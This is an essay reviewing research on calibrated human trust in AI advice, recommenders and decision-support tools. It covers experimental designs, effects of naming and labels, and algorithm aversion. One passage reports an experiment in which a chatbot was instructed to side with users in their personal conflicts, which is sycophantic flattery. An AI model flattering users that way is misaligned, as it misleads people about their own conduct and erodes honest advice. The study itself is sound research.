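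Having to answer before seeing the AI's advice may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, it reduced overreliance compared with a one-step design that included explanations. A plausible reason is that people are harder to sway once they have committed to an answer.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in March 2026. Their participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of them. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted its wrong advice significantly more often than those who saw it from the start, whether or not it came with an explanation. The researchers suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to a second view. But everyone saw the same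 four wrong predictions, and no real student's future was at stake, so the result may not hold for other cases.

The design also affected how much trust people reported. Participants who saw explanations reported more trust in the two-step version (3.34 out of 5) than in the one-step version (3.09). Without explanations, the scores were almost the same (3.20 and 3.25). An experiment's conclusion about whether explanations build trust could therefore depend on which design it used.

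Guo and colleagues found a third pattern when they reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrests. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed it at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Answering first evidently has no single effect that researchers could subtract. They can partly solve this by having a separate group answer without any AI. The advised group then doesn't have to answer first, but researchers learn only what people would have answered on average, so they can't identify the individual decisions that the advice changed.

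### Recommendations and long answers

Most of these measures don't work for recommender systems, because a recommended video is neither right nor wrong. Researchers can still calculate agreement and switch rates. If a woman picks a film, sees a recommendation for another and switches to it, the recommendation influenced her. But final accuracy, RAIR, RSR and d′ for telling right advice from wrong all require a correct answer, so they have no meaning here. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same problem for personal and moral advice, which people increasingly get from chatbots.

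One indirect way to measure whether trust in a recommender system is calibrated is to compare how much people expect to enjoy its suggestions with how much they do enjoy them. If a viewer expects to like three in ten of her feed's suggestions and likes three in ten, her expectations are calibrated. But she normally watches only what appeals to her, so nobody learns whether she would have liked the rest. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having her watch a random selection of the suggestions. Even then, after a month of beekeeping videos, she may enjoy them because the feed has changed her taste. Her enjoyment also does not show whether the app is promoting beehives on which it earns a commission.

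Trust in a long generated answer is hard to score because the answer contains many claims that can each be right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot writes a plan for a weekend trip with ten factual claims, eight of them true. A man deletes one false claim and one true one, and follows the rest. He accepted only part of the plan, so an agreement rate for the whole plan would be meaningless. Counting each claim separately shows that he accepted seven of the eight true claims and one of the two false ones. This is more informative, but two false claims are too few to measure how well he distinguishes true claims from false ones, and the count gives a wrong museum closing time the same weight as a wrong statement about nuts in a restaurant's food.

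Counting claims also misses anything the plan leaves out, such as the key steps that Colombatto and colleagues deleted from AI-written plans. The two-step design doesn't suit these tasks either, because few people could write a full plan before seeing the chatbot's. Guo and colleagues' framework assumes that a person picks either their own answer or the AI's, but people usually edit generated text into a mixture of both. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for open-ended output. For now, experiments on chatbots measure calibration best when the question is short and has a known answer, such as a bus time.

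### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply the idea of calibration far too widely. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips and injures his head. Being right to believe the tool about the path's length did not make his decision a good one.

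In their view, calibration makes sense only for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goal are all known. Many real decisions are large-world problems, in which people cannot list the outcomes and are still working out what they want. There may then be no correct answer to judge the AI against, and the AI may change the person's goals. Following advice is also only one way to handle uncertainty, since the hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Experiments that give people a fixed question and two answers remove these possibilities.

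Defenders of calibration can reply that the hiker's problem is poorly defined. If researchers include shelter and safety in the score, as Guo and colleagues' framework allows, the left path is no longer the right answer, and following the tool counts as a mistake. Benk and Sokol respond that this works only after someone has settled the goals and options, which is often the hardest part of the decision. Their response is convincing in cases such as asking a chatbot whether to change careers.

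This argument is less convincing as a reason to give up calibration, because open decisions contain questions with definite answers. A household may be unsure whether it wants a new heating system, but the government grant that a chatbot mentions either exists or does not. If the household cannot tell which of the chatbot's claims to believe, it may still count on an invented grant, however carefully it thinks about its goals. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for such well-defined problems and object only to its use as a general goal. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already covers part of their concern, since a hiker who judged each of the tool's functions separately would trust it on which path is shorter and look elsewhere for advice about the storm.

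## Experiments that compare kinds of AI or change only the label

Researchers can test whether people trust one kind of AI more than another by having them judge two kinds side by side, or by showing everyone the same system and changing only its name or description. Side-by-side experiments are rare, and the two main ones each compare generative AI with one alternative, so no single experiment ranks all three kinds.

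### Recommendation and generation in imagined systems

Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, asked 280 Italians to read six short scenarios and imagine using the AI system in each. The scenarios covered medicine, insurance and personal relationships, with one system in each domain that recommended something and one that generated something. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system, and whether they would follow it, recommend it to others and admit to using it.

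Overall, people trusted recommendation systems more than generative ones, although the researchers had predicted the opposite because of the excitement about ChatGPT. The difference appeared in insurance and relationships but not in medicine. In insurance, people trusted the generative system less but were about as willing to follow it.

Guidi and colleagues suggest that medicine was an exception because its generative task, creating a diet plan, resembled a recommendation. This is plausible, since a diet plan mostly selects from existing foods, but the exception may not be real. The variation across domains in the trust gap between the two kinds of AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Each domain also had only one scenario of each kind, so a single unappealing scenario could have produced the difference in insurance.

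It is also unclear which kind of system people had in mind when they rated "recommendation". The article defines recommendation systems as ones that suggest information based on a person's past behaviour and preferences, which describes a video feed. But a recommendation in medicine or insurance often rests on an assessment of someone's case, and a tool that makes such an assessment, for example by estimating which policy suits a family, would be decision support. The article describes only the diet-plan task in detail, so the result is not firm evidence that people trust recommender systems in particular more than generative AI.

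The topic mattered much more than the kind of system. Average ratings were above the scale's midpoint for insurance and medicine, and below it for relationships. This matches the Oxford survey, in which far fewer people trusted chatbots on relationships than on health. Trust in generative AI also depended partly on the system's task in *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions*, where people read about systems that helped with decisions, communication, creative work or research.

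Guidi and colleagues think familiarity may explain the preference for recommendation, because people use recommenders every day on streaming services and social media. If so, the trust has a weak basis, since enjoyable film suggestions are no evidence that a system can choose insurance. It is impossible to judge whether participants trusted the imagined systems too much or too little, because those systems had no actual accuracy to compare with that trust.

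### Real answers from ChatGPT and Google

In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more*, McGrath, Cooper and Duenser (2024) asked 199 Americans three obscure questions: what the physicist Lise Meitner was best known for, who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, and which country exports the most quartz. An "AI-assistant" suggested an answer to each. About half of the participants saw text written by ChatGPT, and the rest saw Google's featured snippets, which are passages that Google's software finds on a website and shows with the search results. Participants started with a 20-cent bonus, gained five cents for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one. They could decline to answer.

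The first suggestion was always right, the second was right for some participants and wrong for others, and the third was always wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after answering each question but before learning whether the suggestion was right, and again at the end.

| When people rated their trust | ChatGPT's text | Google's snippets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first question | 5.04 | 4.99 |
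| After the second question | 4.69 | 4.97 |
| After the third question | 4.35 | 4.51 |
| After learning that the third suggestion was wrong | 3.39 | 3.53 |

Overall trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the two sources. People adjusted their trust to the assistant's record. After the third question, those who knew that the second suggestion had been right reported more trust (4.66) than those who knew it had been wrong (4.20). The researchers found no sign that this adjustment depended on the source.

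The article also reports that trust fell more steeply between the first two questions for ChatGPT's text, with an F value of 1.01 and a p-value below 0.001. In this experiment, an F of 1.01 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.39. At least one of the printed figures must be wrong, so this finding should not be used as evidence.

With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to a third of a point on the first question. It used only three questions with fixed answers, so participants couldn't ask the assistant for more detail. In addition, 23% of participants admitted looking for information elsewhere, which the instructions forbade.

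McGrath and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of AI had supplied the answers, so the experiment compares two styles of text and doesn't test whether people would trust the sources differently if they recognised them. It also removes the main difference in how the two sources fail. The researchers made snippets wrong by inserting the false detail from ChatGPT's wrong answer, such as an incorrect author for the *Codex*. In real use, a snippet is more likely to be wrong because the website is wrong or out of date, while a chatbot can make up an author. The result is still relevant to search pages that mix extracts with generated text. If readers trust both about equally, those who overlook the label have little reason to check them differently.

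### The same system under another name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the effect of names alone. In their first experiment, 397 people each rated a system identified only by one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "decision support system". They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex and more capable than a "decision support system", and as more humanlike than systems with most of the other names. They rated a "computer program" as more familiar and easier to control.

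These impressions had no detectable effect on how well people expected the system to perform. Participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better). When it was called "artificial intelligence", the average ranged from about 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness to 3.8 for predicting the weather. Changing the name moved the ratings by at most 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. Langer and colleagues caution that comparing the system with a human may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

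In the second experiment, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that either assigned repair work in a factory or evaluated call-centre employees from recordings. People trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence", but this comparison strictly applies only to the call centre, which the analysis used as its reference case. Trust in a "computer program" did not differ significantly from trust in "artificial intelligence". People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than any other system to evaluate employees but less than any other to assign repairs, so the ranking of names depended on the task.

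The name a study uses for a system could change its conclusion. For the factory task, people trusted the manager significantly more than "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm", but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot". Researchers who had used only "computer program" might have concluded that people trust machines and managers about equally. All the systems in this experiment made decisions without human involvement, so the results may not apply to tools that only advise a person.

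Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) also measured behaviour in two studies from Chile, reported in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*. In the first, 115 people chose between human advice and AI systems with various names for predicting stock prices and measuring romantic attraction. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task, and used the weight of advice to measure how far people followed the advice. People preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot" and followed advice more when it was labelled "algorithm".

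The names "algorithm" and "chatbot" roughly match the contrast between decision support and generative AI, since "algorithm" suggests a system that calculates and "chatbot" one that converses. Participants followed the "algorithm" more on both tasks. This is reasonable for stock prices if someone knows that chatbots can make up figures, but it is much less obvious why a calculation should be better at judging attraction. Participants may have been reacting to the words' general associations, without considering which kind of system suited the task.

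The advantage of "algorithm" may disappear once a system makes a mistake. In three studies from *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023), people responded more favourably after an error if they had read that the system was "AI" rather than "algorithmic". Candrian and Scherer's explanation is that people expect a rule-based system to repeat its error and a self-learning one to improve.

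This would be sensible if the names were accurate, because a fixed rule repeats a mistake until someone rewrites it. But a system can be AI without learning from its latest error. A bank may leave its loan model unchanged for months, and a chatbot may give the same wrong bus time whenever someone asks. Companies also sometimes call simple programs "AI", a practice known as AI washing, which could make users more patient with those programs than they should be.

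### Longer descriptions

The tone of a description may matter little. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommender systems. Each text had two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version about language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think", and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Of the 815 participants, 718 read one of these four versions, and the other 97 read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

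Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Humanlike wording made almost no difference to their answers. The researchers tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. The catastrophe texts did give people a more negative opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so one reading session was enough to change some views.

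Hou and colleagues also tested whether humanlike wording affects people's views of language models and recommenders differently. The evidence favoured no difference for four outcomes and was inconclusive for nine, so the wording might still matter more for one kind of AI than for the other. They did not ask about trust, but they cite an earlier experiment in which humanlike descriptions did not affect trust in an AI system.

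Details about how a system was built may have more influence than tone. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students from computing courses a practice job interview. Some days later, the students received advice and scores for how concise and how anxious their answers were. They believed that AI had produced this feedback, but trained researchers had scored the answers by hand. Half read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts, and the other half that Meta had built an advanced one, trained on 63 million news articles and then adjusted with over 100 interview transcripts.

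The students had rated some of their own answers before they read the description. When they rated those answers again after seeing the system's scores, those with the "advanced" model moved closer to its scores. They also agreed more with its advice and were more willing to apply it in future interviews. Their stated trust was not significantly higher, but with 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

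Chu and colleagues call this a bias, because the quality of the feedback was the same in both groups. The students' reaction was still fairly reasonable, since more data and experienced developers often do produce a better model, and the students had no way of knowing that the description was false. The greater danger is that companies can choose which impressive facts to publish. People without technical training might react less strongly, because "63 million news articles" may mean little to someone who doesn't know how developers train a model. The researchers also suspect that the effect requires some technical knowledge.

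### Labels that warn

Some labels are meant to make people more careful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. They had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners above the chat.

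The simplest banner told people that the chatbot was AI and not human, much like the labels some lawmakers propose. It had no detectable effect on any measure, probably because most people already knew this. A second banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The third banner added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being, and had similar effects on trust. None of the banners reliably changed how much people thought they had been in the right, or whether they intended to make amends.

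The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The second banner reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, slightly less than its effect on performance trust. The margin of error includes both zero and a reduction of up to 0.19, so the warning may have weakened the chatbot's influence a little. The drop in trust was at least in the right direction, because praise from a chatbot that always takes the user's side is no evidence that the user behaved well.

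A label can also lower trust regardless of who or what wrote the text. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read health information written by a human or a language model, with a label that named a human or AI as the source, sometimes falsely.

| Who wrote the text | Average trust with a "human" label | Average trust with an "AI" label |
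| --- | --- | --- |
| A human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| A language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted the language model's text more, but trusted any text less when it was labeled as AI-written. The label had about the same effect on both kinds of text. When the labels were accurate, people still trusted the language model's text slightly more (3.78 versus 3.67).

Labels and text can affect different judgements. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports an experiment with 285 US adults on financial advice from AI. Labelling the source as an expert mainly made people think it knew more, while the style of the advice was more broadly connected with how they judged the message and its safety. A person could therefore accept that a chatbot is not an expert and still find its pension advice convincing because of how it is written.

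### From reading a label to recognising a kind

Label experiments can show how people react once they know what a system is called, but not how often they would work it out on their own. Suppose a woman sees a time for the last bus above her search results. To benefit from recognising the answer as generative AI, she has to notice that a language model wrote it, remember that such models can make up times, and then check the timetable. In a label experiment, the researchers tell participants what the system is called, so they don't have to notice it themselves. Some researchers also make sure that participants remember what they were told. Langer and colleagues excluded people who could not recall the term they had read, and Chu and colleagues made students retake a quiz until they knew the description.

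People's reactions to a label are hard to interpret. If a label has no effect, people may already have known the information in it, or the word may not have led them to expect any particular kind of error. Lower trust could mean that people understood how the system fails, or just that they dislike the word. For example, "chatbot" could lower trust by reminding people of tiresome customer-service windows rather than by making them expect invented facts.

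Researchers could separate these explanations by recording which checks people make. Someone who understands how the kinds of AI differ should check a ranking, a loan score and a chatbot's answer in different ways. The experiments with labels and descriptions measured ratings, intentions or agreement, and none reports which checks people chose.

### When a change in trust improves calibration

A label that changes trust can make calibration better or worse. Suppose people expect a system to be right 85% of the time when it is called an "algorithm" and 70% of the time when it is called a "chatbot". Calling it a "chatbot" makes their trust match its accuracy if it is right 70% of the time, but makes them too distrustful if it is right 85% of the time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly points out that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the accuracy of the advice and on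 the task. A label study that records only the 15-point difference can't show which name leads to better-calibrated trust.

Even a label that corrects excessive trust may not help people spot errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a man 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and he follows 90% of each. After he sees a warning label, he follows 70% of each, so he is no better at telling them apart. He now follows 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but only 56 right ones instead of 72. Giving up 16 right answers to avoid four wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer harms him more than four times as much as a right one helps him.

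A more useful label would make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. McGrath and colleagues varied whether answers were right but did not tell people what kind of AI had supplied them. The health experiment varied the label and the author, but not whether the information was true. A combined experiment could show people right and wrong answers, with accurate labels or none, to test whether knowing the kind of system helps them catch its mistakes.

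## Experiments with recommender systems and decision-support tools

Researchers can test trust in recommenders by comparing what people expected of an item with what they thought of it afterwards. Decision-support tools make forecasts that researchers can check. Experiments with these tools have produced two results that seem to conflict. People abandon a good forecasting tool after seeing it make mistakes, yet they follow advice more closely when they think an algorithm produced it.

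### Expected and actual liking

In an influential 2005 study, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested explanations for book recommendations. People saw the explanation without the book's title and rated how much they expected to like the book. They then read about the book and rated it again. The closer the two ratings were, the better the explanation had informed them. An explanation that showed how similar readers had rated the book led people to overestimate how much they would like it.

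The same method works for a video feed. Suppose a viewer rates four recommended videos from 1 to 5, before and after watching them.

| Video | Expected rating | Rating after watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baking bread | 4 | 4 |
| Decorating cakes | 4 | 2 |
| Beekeeping | 2 | 4 |
| Football | 2 | 2 |

Both columns average 3, so her expectations are calibrated. But they don't help her choose, because she liked one of the two videos she looked forward to and one of the two she didn't. She gave beekeeping and football the same rating before watching, but beekeeping was a welcome surprise and football was irrelevant to her. A researcher has to ask about both expectation and enjoyment to tell these cases apart.

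Recommendations may often surprise people in welcome ways. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues cite a report in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* that roughly two-thirds of the films people rented on Netflix were ones they might never have considered without a recommendation. However, the rentals don't show whether people enjoyed the films.

### A displayed rating changes the answer

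The ratings people give afterwards also reflect more than their enjoyment. Many services show a predicted rating beside each item, and Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) found in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* that people's own ratings move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In one experiment from the team's earlier paper, 206 lay people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Before the episode, some saw an invented prediction of their rating. Those who saw a prediction of 4.5 gave it 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The effect was about as large when people saw the prediction after the episode. It could not then have changed their experience of watching, so at least part of the effect must arise when people decide what rating to give.

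Some participants read that the system was still in an early stage of development. Their ratings differed by 0.25 points between the high and low predictions, compared with 0.70 points among participants who did not read this warning. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people take a recommender's reliability into account, which would suggest that they calibrate their trust to some extent. But with about 30 people in each group, the difference between 0.25 and 0.70 could easily be due to chance.

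In a later experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing a real recommender's predicted ratings. The researchers had raised or lowered some of these predictions by up to 1.5 points. Each added point raised people's ratings by about 0.35 points.

Suppose a system predicts 4 for a film that a woman would have rated 3 without seeing the prediction. If seeing it raises her rating by 0.35 points, to 3.35, the system's apparent error shrinks from 1 point to 0.65. If she had also expected a 4, her expectations look better calibrated than they are. The company may then feed her inflated rating back into the system as evidence of her taste. Researchers can avoid the problem by hiding the prediction until she has rated the film.

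### Who gets the blame for a bad film

Penn State's *Subtle signals can influence whether people trust online recommendations* (2022) describes an experiment in which 226 online crowdworkers received good or bad film recommendations. The researchers varied only how they described the source. One description said the system used the choices of people with similar tastes, another that it looked for films like those the user had chosen before, and a third that it used facts such as age and gender.

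One experiment compared film recommenders based on similar users, on a person's own past choices, and on age and gender. People trusted the one based on similar users most, whether its recommendations were good or bad. With that system and the one based on past choices, they tended to credit themselves for good recommendations and blame the system for bad ones. They did this less with the system based on age and gender, perhaps because they felt they had contributed less to the result.

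Users can fairly take some of the credit for a good recommendation, since a recommender depends on what they watch and rate. They may also be partly responsible for a bad one, for instance if a nephew has been watching cartoons on their account. Well-calibrated trust depends on how often the recommendations are good, regardless of who deserves the credit. Someone who counts the failures against the system but not the successes in its favour will come to trust it too little.

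### Abandoning a better forecaster

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often forecast better than people do, and that people are reluctant to use them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether one reason is that people lose confidence in a formula faster than in a human after seeing both make mistakes. They ran five studies with about 2,400 lay people, some in a university laboratory and some online.

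In the largest study, 1,036 online workers estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, using facts such as population and number of major airports. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Before the main task, some people saw ten of the model's forecasts along with the correct ranks, some made ten forecasts of their own and learned the correct ranks, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecast or their own would determine a bonus of up to a dollar. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the counts.

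| What people had seen before choosing | Chose the model |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

The model's forecasts were off by about four ranks on average, and the participants' by about eight. Most participants who had seen the model perform still chose their own forecasts, although choosing the model would have earned participants an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for their own forecasts.

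Seeing the model's results gave people a more accurate idea of how often it was exactly right, but their reliance on it got worse. People who had seen no results expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. Those who had seen its results expected about 15. On average, people who had seen both the model's results and their own estimated that the model missed by 6.5 ranks and that they missed by 8.3. As a group they correctly judged the model to be the better forecaster, yet 58% of them still chose their own forecasts.

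Dietvorst and colleagues think people learn more from a model's errors than from their own. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.75 among people who had seen no results and 3.34 among those who had seen the model's results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly change people's confidence in themselves. Participants also believed they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They showed little improvement in this task, missing by about 8.3 ranks in both the practice round and the forecast that counted.

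### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. Lay people made an estimate, received advice and revised their estimate. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The table gives the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

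| What people estimated | Participants | Advice from "an algorithm" | Advice from other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger's body weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attracted one stranger would be to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a society for the study of decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected participants to give less weight to the algorithm than to other people.

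People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received advice from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, and others received the estimate of one person picked at random from the same pool. An average of 314 estimates is usually far better than one's own, so the first group should have adopted it almost entirely. The second group should have moved about halfway towards the estimate they received. People moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the single person's. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but underused it by a wider margin.

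Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups estimated a person's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The lay people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the lay people's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. Three forecasts are too few to show who uses advice better, especially since the advice for one gave only a 12% chance to an event that happened. But the result is a reason not to assume that a bank employee will treat a loan score the way a lay person in an experiment would.

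### How both results can be true

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what participants had seen before they chose. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the algorithm had been. In the airline study, more than half of the people who had not seen the model's results also chose it (54% and 60%). Only those who had seen it make mistakes were averse to it.

Confidence in their own judgement also helps explain why people choose not to use a model. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline forecasting task with 403 lay people, who received no feedback. 88% chose the model over another participant's forecast, but only 66% chose it over their own. In another study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose the model less often when less accurate forecasts could still earn a bonus. The easier bonus rule made them more confident in themselves but did not reduce their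 confidence in the model.

Some of what researchers call algorithm aversion is attachment to one's own opinion. That can't explain all of it, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model's errors also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

The type of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It finds that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human. This fits older experiments, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which people relied on friends rather than recommender systems for books, films and jokes. The attraction experiment fits less well, unless it matters that participants were predicting a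 stranger's taste and not their own. The meta-analysis also provides somewhat indirect evidence, because separate coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was.

On average, the aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time. The difference varied with the name researchers gave the system and the area of use. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people split about evenly when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

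For calibration, it is therefore more useful to ask whether people use an algorithm more when it is better than they are than whether they are averse to algorithms in general. The airline study's results on the first question are discouraging.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

Letting people make even small adjustments to an algorithm's predictions can reduce their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 lay people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 school students had scored in a mathematics test. They told participants that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

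People who chose the model in that second group changed its predictions by 4.7 percentiles on average, less than half of the permitted adjustment. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. Being able to adjust the model also kept people from losing confidence in it after it made mistakes.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task and 280 lay people recruited online. Participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. 51% used the model when they could not change its predictions, and 74% did when they could change them by up to 50 bikes. The effect appeared again but was about half as large as in the original experiment.

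Letting people adjust a model's predictions works by getting them to use the model at all, but it doesn't seem to make them good at knowing when to change its answer. Participants who saw every prediction and could change it freely were off by 100 bikes on average, while the model was off by about 80, so the average participant would have done better to leave the predictions unchanged. Still, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

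Both experiments also used a model that forecast better than most participants, so relying on it more improved their forecasts. If the model were poor, letting people correct it could increase overreliance, because they may feel safe using any model they can correct.

### Explaining the model

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show people how a model works. Half of their participants saw charts of how much each factor, such as temperature or time of day, added to the predicted number of rentals. The model was simple enough for these charts to describe it fully. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the charts used it, compared with 60% of those who didn't see them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

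The charts may have improved accuracy slightly. People who saw them were off by 109 bikes on average, compared with 116 for the rest, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. They also point out that people saw the charts once, before the task began. Explaining each prediction when someone has to decide about it might help more.

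However, Bohlen and colleagues note that an experiment published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found that people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, transparent model than one whose workings they couldn't see.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, in which people used an algorithm more for financial or health-related tasks when it was labelled as learning. This fits Candrian and Scherer's idea that people forgive errors they expect a system to stop making. The label improves calibration only if the algorithm is actually learning.

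### Making people think first

These remedies aim to increase the use of good tools, while others aim to stop people from following bad advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, about 200 lay people looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce each meal's carbohydrates. The researchers tested three ways of making participants think: having them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, making them wait for it, and making them ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

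People gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction would probably drop these. The designs also helped mainly people who enjoy mental effort. Their benefit may depend on the task, since Spillner and colleagues found in 2026 that answering before seeing the advice made people accept more of it when it was wrong.

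Whether people accept a tool's output also depends on which choice takes extra effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 lay crowdworkers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people who flagged an error also had to correct it, they became more likely to accept wrong figures. A bank might naturally ask employees for a written reason whenever they overrule a loan score. If employees respond as the crowdworkers did, they will let more bad scores through under that rule. Asking for a reason in every case would not favour agreement in the same way.

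Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in this experiment. The best predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, which they had reported a week or more earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. This may still be consistent with the finding that reported trust predicts behaviour only weakly, since the best of several predictors can be weak.

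### People with AI against AI alone

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no clear difference.

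People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at spotting bad advice about it. If so, lay users are least able to recognise errors in the tools that could help them most. The meta-analysis covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and mixes lay people with professionals, so its averages may not hold for today's tools or for any particular group.

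### How soon experience corrects trust

Viewers' feedback on recommended videos is fast but somewhat unreliable, because a displayed rating can shift their opinions and they may blame the system for failures without crediting it for successes. The sitcom, joke and film experiments measured ratings, trust and blame, so they do not show whether an odd recommendation makes people use a recommender less afterwards. Seeing a forecasting model make mistakes clearly does make people less likely to use it, although more than four in ten of those who had watched the airline model make mistakes still chose it.

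Those participants learned the right answer immediately after every forecast, which rarely happens with a real decision-support tool. Even this feedback did not always show which forecaster was better. In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, 90 people predicted the success of 15 business students and saw the model's predictions. The model did better on average, but over those 15 cases it did no better than 29 of the 90 participants, so their own experience gave them no reason to prefer it.

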